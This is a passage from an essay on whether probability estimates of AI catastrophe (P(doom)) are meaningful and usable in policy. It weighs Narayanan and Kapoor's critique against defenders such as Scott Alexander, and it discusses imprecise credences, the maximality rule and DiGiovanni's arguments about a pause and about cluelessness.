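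The subjective Bayesian is more convincing on the other point, that everyone who worries or declines to worry about AI has some starting belief, whether or not they put a number on it, and that other people can inspect a stated prior. If Ann says only that she is at 9%, a listener who disagrees cannot tell whether they disagree with her starting belief or with her reading of the incident. If she says that she started at 1% and that the incident was worth a factor of 10, the listener can accept the factor, replace her 1% with their own 5%, and get 34%. They now know that they disagree only about the starting point. Davidson published an online calculator with his report for the same purpose, so that a reader who thinks 1/300 is absurd can enter another number and see how the 8% changes.

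## The charge that AI risk numbers are ungrounded guesses

A listener who can see Ann's starting belief still has to decide whether to take it seriously. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not take such estimates seriously when they concern human extinction. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask how they got the figure before acting on it. They think people have forgotten to ask this about AI.

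They object to using extinction forecasts in public policy. They accept probabilities for one-off events in principle, do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic activity, and allow that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They say better evidence could in theory change their minds about policy use, though they don't expect any soon.

### Three ways to justify a probability

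Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways: inductively, deductively or by subjective judgement.

Induction means basing an estimate on past cases, as a car insurer does with the accident records of similar drivers. Choosing the reference class always takes some judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat the problem as a matter of degree. For a coin toss, past tosses are an excellent guide. For car accidents, a different choice of data might move the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder in politics. Tetlock's example is a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015 but could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. A reference class for extinction by AI is much harder still to find. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents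 with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to predict whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

Deduction means calculating from a model that both sides trust. Their illustration is a Sherlock Holmes story in which a thief hunts for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Holmes puts the chance of catching him at exactly two-thirds. He can be so precise because he has worked out everything about the thief's behaviour except which bust holds the jewel.

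Narayanan and Kapoor think these methods succeed for only one extinction risk, asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to ones too large and rare for anyone to have seen. Physicists can then use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. A sceptic can check each part of the calculation. With AI, the main unknowns are technological progress and governance. Some researchers have estimated how much computing general AI will need by assuming that it must match the human brain and making assumptions about how much computing a brain does. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far shakier than the asteroid work, and even a perfect estimate would not show whether people would lose control of the AI.

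The asteroid case is a little less clear-cut than they suggest, because an estimate of the full risk includes a guess about human behaviour. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that nobody has a reliable way to estimate whether humanity would manage to deflect a large asteroid. For AI, nearly all of the risk estimate depends on guesses of this kind.

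The remaining possible basis is subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny can ground a forecast independently. In their view, a forecaster's intuition is worth something if it draws on past cases or a sound theory, even if the forecaster can't explain how. Without either, "all that forecasters can do is to make up a number". As evidence they cite the written reasoning of XPT participants. One idea was that AI would wipe out humanity by accident while cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that it would look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor found little use of quantitative models, and the estimates differed by orders of magnitude.

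Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of predicting elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, and that forecasting scores can't detect exaggeration of very rare risks. Even with a better model, forecasters would need judgement to estimate the chance that the model is wrong, because the model can't provide that estimate.

People who repeat this argument often combine three complaints: that the number has no grounds, that writing a guess as a number gives it undeserved authority, and that a state shouldn't impose burdens on people because of beliefs it can't justify to them. One complaint can apply without another. A forecaster who says "this is a wild guess, but 5%" may have no grounds for the number but mislead nobody. A number with excellent grounds would still be a poor basis for a law if officials kept those grounds secret.

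### Whether the numbers have any grounds

Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He asks for the probability of heads for a fair coin, for a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process whose outcomes someone has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without saying how. The answer is 50% each time, although the person answering knows a lot about the fair coin and nothing about the unknown process. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much knowledge went into it, which people can ask about separately.

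Alexander then gives the example of Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters. Suppose they put the impeachment of a president at 17%. About 17% of the things they rate at 17% happen, they move the number in the right direction when news arrives, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better in the long run than one who picked some other number. Alexander thinks it is natural to call such a number the chance of the event happening. If someone insists that it isn't really a probability, he offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

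Alexander seems right about impeachment. But the Cosmos Institute replies that Samotsvety earned trust through a long record of forecasts that people could check. Nobody has a comparable record on extinction, so success in forecasting impeachments does little to support Alexander's own estimate of a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity by 2100.

Alexander's argument about AI is better. He argues that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that most people find this answer absurd because they know something. They know that most technologies don't destroy the world, that the world has lasted a very long time, and that AI is more likely to destroy it than a new way of cracking walnuts is. Weighing such facts leads to a rough estimate, and Alexander sees no reason to put it in words instead of a number.

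*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) makes the objection more formally. It describes two ideal reasoners whose concepts differ as programming languages do, so a prediction that is simple for one is complicated for the other. Catastrophe may be the default prediction for one reasoner and a contrived one for the other, and the data now coming in can't settle which set of concepts is better. A commenter on the post replied that scientists who had never seen a meteor impact could still work out its effects from physics and geology, and that everyday facts about algorithms, economics and geopolitics bear on AI in the same way. That comparison is too generous to AI forecasting, because people who apply economics and geopolitics to AI don't reach roughly the same answer, as physicists applying the same laws do. But it does show that there can be evidence for or against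 an unprecedented event.

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, makes a similar point about war in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. The same day, *Foreign Policy* published an article arguing that Moscow probably wouldn't attack. The forecast had risen to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February.

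These forecasts were clearly more useful than the headlines. They also had advantages that an extinction forecast lacks, including earlier Russian attacks to compare with and an answer within ten weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably not object to them. They want policymakers to use forecasts of meaningful AI milestones too. When they wrote, the Metaculus forecast for "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 was 96%. They agreed with the figure but thought it unimportant, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They say they would favour making the safe transition to general AI a global priority if they believed there was a 96% chance of actual parity. So a forecast of something unprecedented could change their view of policy if they found it convincing.

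General knowledge about technology, competition and accidents gives AI risk numbers some grounding, so the charge that they have none is too strong. That knowledge is enough to make both 0% and 99.9% look unreasonable, but it helps much less in choosing between 0.1% and 20%.

### Whether a number makes a guess look better than it is

People are used to probabilities that come from some method, so they may trust a number more than the hunch behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that figure about a thousand times too high to be called techno-optimistic.

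Alexander and Hickman reply that words are worse than numbers. "Very unlikely" describes both a human trip to Pluto by 2050 and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, though only the second would need new physics. Hickman cites a survey in which 23 NATO officers gave very different probabilities for the same phrases. She also criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for calling a risk "negligible" without saying what that means. This is slightly unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible.

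One of Hickman's examples unintentionally shows that stating probabilities as numbers can also make inconsistent beliefs easier to spot. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1% chance. These beliefs are inconsistent because a 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it, already comes to one in 100,000, which is ten times the total risk the person stated. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the person had said only that they were "barely worried" and would be "quite worried" after an attack.

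In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) used survey experiments to test how numerical probabilities affect national security professionals. Those who were given numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, roughly the opposite of what critics of precise numbers feared. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, particularly among the least accurate. Estimating probabilities numerically may therefore be more dangerous than reading someone else's numerical estimates. It's hard to say how far these findings apply to extinction, because officials have no experience with either the event or probabilities of that kind.

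Alexander leaves readers to ask how much thought went into a number, which works well in conversation but badly for someone watching the news. He also says that quoting the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% estimate is like saying that climatologists believe in global warming, because it tells people that an expert has arguments they can look up. But climatologists can test their models against measured temperatures, so the two sets of arguments aren't equally good.

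To make policy, officials need to know how good the arguments are. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the probability that a judgement is true from an analyst's confidence in reaching it. Two risks of 3% might call for different policies if only one estimate rests on solid evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite the paper, think AI extinction forecasts do badly on two of its three dimensions of confidence, because the evidence is poor and reasonable opinions vary widely. Alexander could accept all of this, since he never claimed that the probability itself conveys the information. Forecasters can largely answer this charge by publishing their reasoning next to the number. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the XPT for doing so, and say policymakers should ignore surveys that only report researchers' average answers.

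### Imposing costs on people who reject the forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor would still object if a government used a forecaster's estimate to restrict open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, even if the forecaster had labeled it a rough guess. People can't opt out of a law the way a bettor can ignore a tipster's odds. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state may not restrict freedom on the basis of a disputed belief that people could reasonably reject. Governments owe an explanation to the people and companies harmed by the restriction, and the forecaster has to provide it.

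Whether these estimates are grounded matters because even a small probability of extinction has drastic consequences in a cost-benefit analysis. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. A government that accepted the 1% estimate might consider stopping AI development altogether. Some people also count the future lives that extinction would prevent, which makes almost any probability above zero outweigh all other considerations. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

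Alexander's defence of probabilities doesn't address this charge. Hickman comes closer, because she thinks the details of people's P(doom) matter less to policymakers than knowing what the precursors of a catastrophe would look like and what level of risk they find unacceptable. Officials can watch for precursors without restricting anybody, so most of what she recommends seems legitimate under Narayanan and Kapoor's principle. But she doesn't say what would justify a restriction.

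Leaving AI alone also involves a view about the risk, however. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander attacks the economist Tyler Cowen for arguing that people should go ahead with AI because nobody can foresee the effects of such a technology. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would conclude that it was safe just because there was no base rate for such an event. Past cases don't settle the matter for AI because people can pick whichever ones suit them. None of a hundred or so major inventions has killed humanity, but by Alexander's count more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times. *Radical Optionality* (2026), a proposal for governing AI, likewise warns that uncertainty tempts governments to delay and that delay has its own risks.

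Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the crude form of this fallacy, since they want governments to adopt policies that would do some good whether the risk is large or negligible. But they also said that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter under their essay asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate, and Hickman asks how large the increase would be.

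Their later essays give part of an answer. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that the consequences of every policy, including inaction, are too uncertain for cost-benefit analysis to work, and that governments should prefer measures that do no harm if their assumptions turn out wrong, such as research funding, transparency rules and whistleblower protection. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that a measure needs more justification if it responds to harms that haven't happened yet, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They would rather governments help hospitals, power grids and other likely targets withstand attacks than limit access to AI, which they think would gain a few months at most before others caught up.

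The Cosmos Institute also thinks that governments don't need P(doom). They already prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one, by funding several approaches at once, choosing cheap, reversible measures, and waiting for observable milestones before committing more.

Policies that are safe on every view eventually run out, though. Narayanan and Kapoor list some measures, such as promoting open models, that would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend that governments cautiously pursue these for now. Suppose such a measure brings a benefit *B* if AI turns out to be normal and a loss *L* if it doesn't, and let *p* be the probability that it doesn't. By the usual expected-value calculation, the measure is worth taking only if

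(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*, which means *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

If the loss *L* would be 99 times the benefit *B*, anyone who recommends the measure on these grounds acts as if *p* were below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can estimate *B* and *L* either, and that some freedoms shouldn't enter the calculation at all. Those are reasonable objections to the formula, but a government still has to decide whether to promote open models, and promoting them is a gamble on *p* even if the government never considers it.

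The disagreement is then about who has to justify themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want to restrict freedom, so they look for reasons the forecasts might be too high and leave aside reasons they might be too low. Placing the burden there is sensible for most products. It's less clearly fair when the danger would also fall on people who never agreed to it, since they too could reasonably reject the disputed belief that the AI is safe.

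### Who ends up forecasting AI risk

Some doubts about these forecasts concern the people who make them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many researchers enter AI because they believe it can change the world, and so naturally find it easier to believe it could end the world. They add that in the smaller AI safety community, a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues treat AI forecasting as one of the main ways that community develops and passes on its ideas, along with online forums, research papers and prize competitions.

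Nuño Sempere, a member of Samotsvety, the team Alexander holds up as a model, has similar doubts. His *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* argues that selection affects the arguments as well as the people. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case that AI is dangerous, and no community has put the same effort into the case against. Someone who hears the argument and thinks the risk is obviously below one in a million will usually work on something else, so the best version of their objection may never get written. In a discussion he quotes, his teammates compare this with Christian apologetics, where believers have a ready answer to every common objection because far more people work full time on defending the faith than on attacking it. Sempere also finds it suspicious that people tend to become more worried about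 AI after they move to the San Francisco Bay Area.

One caution in the same discussion is that defenders of evolution once had a similar stock of ready answers to creationists, and they were right. A selection effect is a reason to give less weight to agreement within a community, but it doesn't show whether the community is right or how much to adjust. Sempere himself still puts the probability of doom at about 10% and objects to estimates of 80% and above.

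Researchers can sometimes test for selection effects. FRI reweighted the LEAP panel to allow for its surplus of effective altruists and found little change. That is mildly reassuring about who joined the panel, but reweighting can't correct for people who left the field, or never entered it, because they found the subject silly.

### How careful people can be wrong by a factor of a thousand

titotal offers several reasons for the enormous spread in estimates, and some would apply even to a perfectly representative group. One is that small probabilities have no natural floor. Someone who has to guess the population of Tanzania knows that it must lie somewhere between about ten thousand and a billion, which limits how wrong they can be. The risk of extinction from some cause could be one in ten or one in a trillion, and nothing in the question rules out either.

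Even good data may do little to ground an estimate of extinction risk. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and found that attacks become rarer in a regular pattern as the death toll rises. titotal extended this trend to an attack that kills everyone and got a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years, then advised readers not to take the number very seriously. The trend holds over three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation adds seven more. Even a slight bend in the trend could lower the estimate by a factor of a thousand. Astronomers also extrapolate to asteroid impacts that nobody has seen, but physics gives them a reason to expect the pattern to continue.

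Modesty can also cause errors. Someone who knows little about volcanoes might put the chance of a major eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next 50 years at 5%, because it would feel arrogant to be 99% sure there won't be one. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Anyone who follows Alexander's advice to start from 50% when they have no knowledge risks this kind of error. He is right that people nearly always know something, but they may not realise how strongly what they know counts against a particular disaster.

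Breaking a forecast into steps can produce the opposite error. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which gives about 1.6% overall. But a candidate who survives one stage is probably stronger than he looked, and so has a better than even chance of surviving the next. Forecasts of AI catastrophe often have several steps too, and titotal warns that errors in them compound. If the probability at each of six steps were twice as high as it should be, the final estimate would be 64 times too high.

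People also copy each other's estimates. If a respected thinker puts the risk of a new danger at 5%, others may settle near that number until it looks moderate. titotal suspects that 0.1% could have caught on just as easily. These errors don't all push estimates in the same direction, which makes them harder to correct than the upward bias that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect. titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them.

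### What P(doom) leaves out

By 2026 some of the people most worried about AI had also turned against P(doom). One of their complaints is that "doom" has no fixed definition. A person who expects AI to seize control and leave a few thousand survivors could honestly answer 0% if "doom" means extinction and 90% if it means catastrophe. Because "40%" sounds precise, a listener may not think to ask what the speaker means, as they would on hearing "I'm worried about AI." Defenders of asking for P(doom) reply that it still separates people who think the risk is under 0.1% from people who think it is over 10%, and that this difference often explains why they want different policies. That seems a reasonable defense of using the question to start a conversation.

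A harder problem is that the risk depends on what people do about it. A commenter under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasts AI with asteroids, where forecasters can estimate the danger if nobody intervenes. That baseline makes no sense for AI, which wouldn't exist without human activity. Climate scientists at least have a reasonably clear idea of business as usual without efforts to cut emissions. AI companies try to make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of making a good product, so it isn't clear what "no safety effort" would mean. The commenter concludes that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless.

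A forecaster can state the risk separately for different policies, which is more informative than a single overall figure. Suppose one adviser thinks the risk is 40% if companies race ahead and 2% if governments make them slow down, and is 90% confident that governments will do so. Her overall figure is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 6%. Another adviser also says 6%, but thinks the risk is the same whatever governments do. A minister who asks only for P(doom) will hear the same answer from both. If the minister decides that 6% is tolerable and drops the plan to slow companies down, the first adviser's figure rises to 40%.

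## Whether a belief should be one number or a range

Both of the minister's advisers could name a figure. A third might have done just as much work and could rule out 0.1% and 90%, yet see no reason to believe 6% rather than 3% or 15%. If the minister insists, the third adviser will pick a number, but she doesn't think it represents what she believes. Philosophers say she has an imprecise credence, which they represent with a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

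The usual case for representing a belief as a range is that some evidence is too thin, or too conflicting, to support one number. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues against this view but starts from two of the best examples for it. In the first, from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger in the street pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It's hard to see why a bystander should be 44% confident that more toothpaste comes next, rather than 21% or 78%.

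The second is a coin from a factory that can make coins of any bias. Most people would say 50% for heads. If they get there by spreading their credence evenly over every possible bias, they must also give a probability of 17/101 to getting fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses, which is just over the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. James Joyce, who gave the accuracy argument for coherence, doubts that knowing nothing about a coin could justify such a specific comparison.

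### DiGiovanni's example of pausing AI

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) applies this idea to whether working towards a pause in AI development would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. A pause might let safety research catch up and give governments time to prepare. It might also come too early, when AI models are still too unlike the dangerous ones for the research to carry over. Chips and better algorithms could accumulate during the pause, so that progress jumps when it ends. Or cautious developers might obey the pause while reckless ones ignore it.

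DiGiovanni's imagined forecaster tries various reference classes and considers what experts think, but still can't say whether a pause is more likely to lower or raise the risk. The arguments on each side don't seem equally strong, so 50% is wrong too. If pressed, the forecaster would say "lower", but the answer feels arbitrary.

DiGiovanni writes this belief as a range, a 45% to 65% probability that a pause would lower the risk. Strictly, the belief is a set of complete probability assignments, each based on a different weighting of the same considerations. Carr compares the set to a committee that decides by unanimous vote, because the forecaster is more confident of one claim than another only if every assignment in the set gives the first claim a higher probability.

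A range of probabilities can be treated as a committee whose members each hold one probability and update it by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. If a person's range for AI catastrophe runs from 1% to 50%, an incident that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not would widen the range to between 9% and 91%. Further incidents of the same strength would then narrow it.

DiGiovanni offers the case as an illustration, and isn't confident that anyone's belief about a pause should be this indeterminate. He claims that a belief can be rational without being a single number.

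### What a range does not mean

An imprecise credence is different from wide error bars, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone who gives general AI a 90% chance of arriving between 2029 and 2060 has a wide range of years, but can still have an exact probability for each year in it.

Having low confidence in a number is another distinct case, as with Alexander's factory coin, whose bias is unknown. After three heads in a row, a person would stay at 50% for a coin they know is fair, but under Laplace's rule they would go from 50% to 80% for the factory coin. Philosophers call the credence about the fair coin more resilient. Both credences are still single numbers, and Carr thinks differences in resilience already account for much of what people want ranges to express.

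DiGiovanni's forecaster has already done the work, and might do more without ever arriving at one number. This differs from a forecaster who has spent ten minutes on a question and says "30% to 50%", meaning that they expect to settle on a number in that range after a week's work. DiGiovanni is also not discussing how to report a belief, as when someone who believes 40% says "35 to 45" to avoid sounding too sure.

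### Why a little more evidence may change nothing

People who put a belief at 50% respond to weak evidence differently from people who give a range around 50%. For example, nearly 34,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause. Suppose a forecaster gives their opinion some weight and the count rises to 40,000. The increase might have a likelihood ratio of 1.05 in favour of the view that a pause lowers the risk.

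If slight evidence in favor of a pause moves a forecaster from exactly 50% to 51%, the forecaster now thinks a pause is more likely to help than to hurt. A forecaster with a range of 45% to 65% moves to about 46% to 66%, which still includes 50%, and so still has no verdict. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. It shows that the two sides were not exactly tied, since any small addition would have broken a tie.

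The forecaster has used the evidence, since both ends of the range moved. A likelihood ratio of 1.22 would raise the low end to 50%, and one of 1.86 in the other direction would lower the high end to 50%. The range therefore shows that the forecaster is closer to favouring a pause than to opposing one.

DiGiovanni concludes that research on tractable questions may not change the verdict if the answer also depends on questions that nobody can make progress on. This seems right about a single study, but small updates add up, and five independent pieces of evidence as strong as those signatures would raise the low end of the range above 50%. His conclusion therefore also requires assuming that the intractable questions keep the range wide whatever else people learn.

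### The maximality rule

Someone with a single probability can choose the option with the highest expected value, but someone with a set of probabilities needs another rule. DiGiovanni starts from maximality, under which a person prefers one option to another if and only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set.

Suppose a policy costs 5 and averts a loss of 100 that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. Its expected gain is

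100*p* − 5

which is positive when *p* is above 5%. An adviser who believes *p* is 10% expects a gain of 5 and recommends the policy. If her credence runs from 2% to 30%, the expected gain runs from −3 to +25, and maximality neither requires nor forbids it. The table shows how the verdict depends on the cost.

| Cost of the policy | Gain if *p* = 2% | Gain if *p* = 10% | Gain if *p* = 30% | Verdict for the range 2% to 30% |
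|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +9 | +29 | Required |
| 4 | −2 | +6 | +26 | Optional |
| 5 | −3 | +5 | +25 | Optional |
| 31 | −29 | −21 | −1 | Forbidden |

Cutting the cost from 5 to 4 is another mild sweetening, and the policy is still optional. This shows that the adviser isn't indifferent, because an indifferent person would take the policy as soon as it got cheaper.

Maximality compares options one probability at a time, so it can rank two options even when their ranges of expected gain overlap. Suppose a second policy averts the same loss at a cost of 6. Its expected gain runs from −4 to +24, almost the same range as the first policy's −3 to +25. But its expected gain is 1 lower at every value of *p*, so nobody should choose it over the first.

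That still leaves the choice between the first policy and doing nothing. DiGiovanni suggests making that choice on other grounds, such as moral constraints that don't depend on adding up consequences. For example, a minister might reject the policy because it breaks a promise, or adopt it because the government owes protection to the people at risk.

### Whether the ends of the range are just as arbitrary

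Carr objects that if the toothpaste evidence can't single out 44%, it also can't single out a range of 20% to 80% over a range of 20% to 80.001%. Defenders of ranges could respond that several ranges are reasonable, but then defenders of single numbers can say the same about single numbers, and ranges lose their advantage.

A more extreme response is to require a range of 0% to 100% whenever nobody knows the physical chances. Carr points out that this rule would cover almost everything people are uncertain about. The rule would also stop them from learning, because Bayes' rule leaves that range unchanged after any evidence short of proof.

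The most natural response is that the range has blurry edges, so probabilities near them should get less weight. Suppose the adviser gives a weight of 30% to a risk of 2%, 50% to a risk of 10%, and 20% to a risk of 30%. The weighted average is 11.6%. If she acts on it, she behaves like someone whose credence is 11.6%. Carr concludes that the weights are her credences about which credence the evidence supports. On Carr's view, people with unclear evidence can have one number and be unsure whether it's the right one.

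DiGiovanni concedes that the ends of a range are arbitrary and that no exact range describes a vague belief perfectly. He thinks a range still involves less arbitrary choice than a number, and that having to make some choices arbitrarily is no reason to make all of them that way. He also doubts that people can find the weights, since the considerations that kept them from settling on one number will usually keep them from settling on one set of weights.

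Equal weights don't solve this problem. The midpoint of 2% and 30% is 16%. But suppose the adviser got her range by multiplying a 10% to 50% chance that an AI system turns out to be dangerous by a 20% to 60% chance that its developers then fail to contain it. Taking the midpoint of each of those ranges first gives 30% × 40%, or 12%. A policy that costs 14 looks worthwhile at 16% but wasteful at 12%.

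Carr seems to have refuted the claim that unclear evidence requires some particular range. By analogy, if someone promises a lecturer £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers, and the trousers are a borderline case, it may be indeterminate whether that person owes the money. It doesn't follow that they must somehow indeterminately pay it. But Carr concludes only that a single number is always allowed, which is compatible with DiGiovanni's main claim that it isn't always required.

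### Whether every choice reveals a number

A government must either adopt the policy or reject it. At a cost of 5, adopting it makes sense only if *p* is above 5%, so a minister who adopts it seems to have a credence above 5%. Nate Soares, whom DiGiovanni quotes, accepts that people can't generate precise credences and can't trust introspection, but insists that they still have to turn their uncertainty into a decision.

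DiGiovanni answers that a choice may show nothing about *p*, because the minister may have made it for one of those other reasons. He also sees no reason to treat the number someone gives under pressure as their real belief. That number may be better than the other single numbers without being better than a range.

A person's choices may not even fit a single probability. Suppose the adviser wouldn't introduce the policy if it cost 4, but wouldn't repeal it if it were already in force and cost 6. For someone who maximizes expected value, the first choice is justified only if *p* is at most 4%, and the second only if *p* is at least 6%. Maximality permits both choices if the adviser's range for *p* is 2% to 30%.

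Critics say this freedom can lead the adviser to pass up a certain profit. Suppose she is offered a ticket for 4 that pays 100 if the loss occurs, and is later offered 6 to sell an identical ticket. Maximality lets her decline both offers, although accepting both would have made her 2 for certain. Elga published an argument of this kind in 2010, and it is related to the Dutch book arguments used to defend coherence.

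The problem goes away if she treats the offers as one plan. Accepting both beats declining both by 2 at every probability, so under maximality she may not decline both. DiGiovanni relies on a principle of this sort, under which people take their earlier choices into account. Carr notes that it is controversial to make what is rational now depend on what someone did before. That dependence seems acceptable, at least for people who can remember what they turned down. Someone who doesn't know the offers are coming can still miss the guaranteed gain of 2.

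### Whether ranges permit almost anything

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has compared a charity that distributes bednets against malaria with one that grants wishes to sick children. Bednets save lives, but they may also affect population growth, which may in turn affect natural resources, wild animals, technology and perhaps the risk of extinction. If some reasonable way of weighing these effects favours granting wishes, maximality allows a donor who cares about every consequence to choose either charity. Some philosophers conclude from this that something is wrong with imprecise credences.

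DiGiovanni replies that the rule works for ordinary goals. For example, using the pavement is safer than wandering blindly into the road under any sensible probability. If the rule gives no guidance when people try to improve the whole future of the universe, he thinks the problem may be the goal. He adds that disliking a conclusion about charity is a bad reason to change one's beliefs about the evidence.

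That last reply is fair, but it defends only the range. Maximality, the rule for acting on the range, faces a separate objection. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026) describes an action whose effects could range from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing lifelong torture for a whole group. Maximality makes this action optional because it does slight harm at one end of the range. In the policy example, at a cost of 5, a range of 4.9% to 30% leaves the policy optional, while a range of 5.1% to 30% makes it compulsory. It's odd for so much to depend on the end of a range that DiGiovanni himself calls vague.

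Vinding prefers to say that one option can be better than another to a degree. One formula he considers divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected value by the sum of half the ranges' widths. For the policy with a range of 2% to 30%, the result is 11/14, or about 0.79, in the policy's favour. However, Jesse Clifton, who worked with DiGiovanni on the earlier writing behind the 2025 essay, points out that adding the same side effects to both options can reverse the result. This is a serious defect in a rule for choosing between options.

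Elliott Thornley found a different problem with maximality. Suppose someone's credence in a claim runs from 30% to 70%, and they can choose 40 for certain, a bet that pays 100 if the claim is true, or a bet that pays 100 if it is false. Each bet's expected value ranges from 30 to 70, so neither beats the sure 40 under every probability, and maximality permits taking the 40. But the 40 is never the best option, because at least one bet has an expected value of 50 or more at any probability. Choosing between the bets with a fair coin has an expected value of exactly 50 whatever the probability, so a person who can do that shouldn't take the 40.

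In the discussion of his *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), Thornley says that among options that are uniquely best under at least one probability, he would try to choose the one favoured by the single probability he would give if forced, which makes his best guess a tie-breaker. Clifton objects that such an option may be terrible under the other probabilities. Thornley also conceded to another commenter that his practical test for ruling options out doesn't work.

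Vinding and Thornley wrote their essays for a competition that invited criticism of a stronger argument by DiGiovanni. His *Cluelessness* (2026) concludes that people understand the total consequences of their actions too coarsely to be justified in preferring any action to another on the basis of those consequences. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the competition drew 76 essays. Thornley won and Vinding shared second place, but the judges said their minds had "not been significantly changed". DiGiovanni himself was a judge, alongside Mogensen and Clifton, so their verdict is weak evidence that the argument withstood the criticism.

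### What evidence could settle

Some critics of ranges think experience has already shown that a belief should be a single number. Superforecasters give precise probabilities on geopolitical questions where the evidence is unclear, and they do much better than chance. Gregory Lewis argues that this record justifies trusting similar guesses about which actions do good.

DiGiovanni accepts the record but says it doesn't settle how precise to be about unfamiliar things. Nobody has shown that superforecasters are calibrated about the far future, and Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Decisions also combine many estimates. If a catastrophe needs four things to happen, and the probability of each given the ones before it is in a fairly narrow range, 40% to 60%, the overall probability is anywhere from 2.6% to 13%. That range includes the policy's break-even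 point of 5%.

This answer works well for distant catastrophes but poorly for next year's AI test scores, which are much closer to the questions superforecasters answer well. For such questions, researchers can measure how much precision helps by rounding forecasts to the nearest 5% or 10% and checking whether their accuracy scores get worse. They can repeat this for questions one, three and ten years ahead. If rounding makes no difference at one of these distances, the extra digits carried no detectable information.

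*Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer simulation in which players watch four tosses of a coin of unknown bias, then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstain. They play 1,000 rounds with the same coin and remember every toss. A player who starts with credence spread evenly over all the possible biases, as Laplace did, has done at least as well as every rival tested so far, and better than the players with imprecise credences.

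So precise credences can work well even for someone who starts out knowing nothing about the coin's bias. But the players know the bias never changes, and they receive thousands of relevant observations. A forecaster of AI catastrophe has neither advantage. DiGiovanni would add that judging a method by its average score over many problems requires a view about which problems resemble the real one, and the two sides disagree partly about that.

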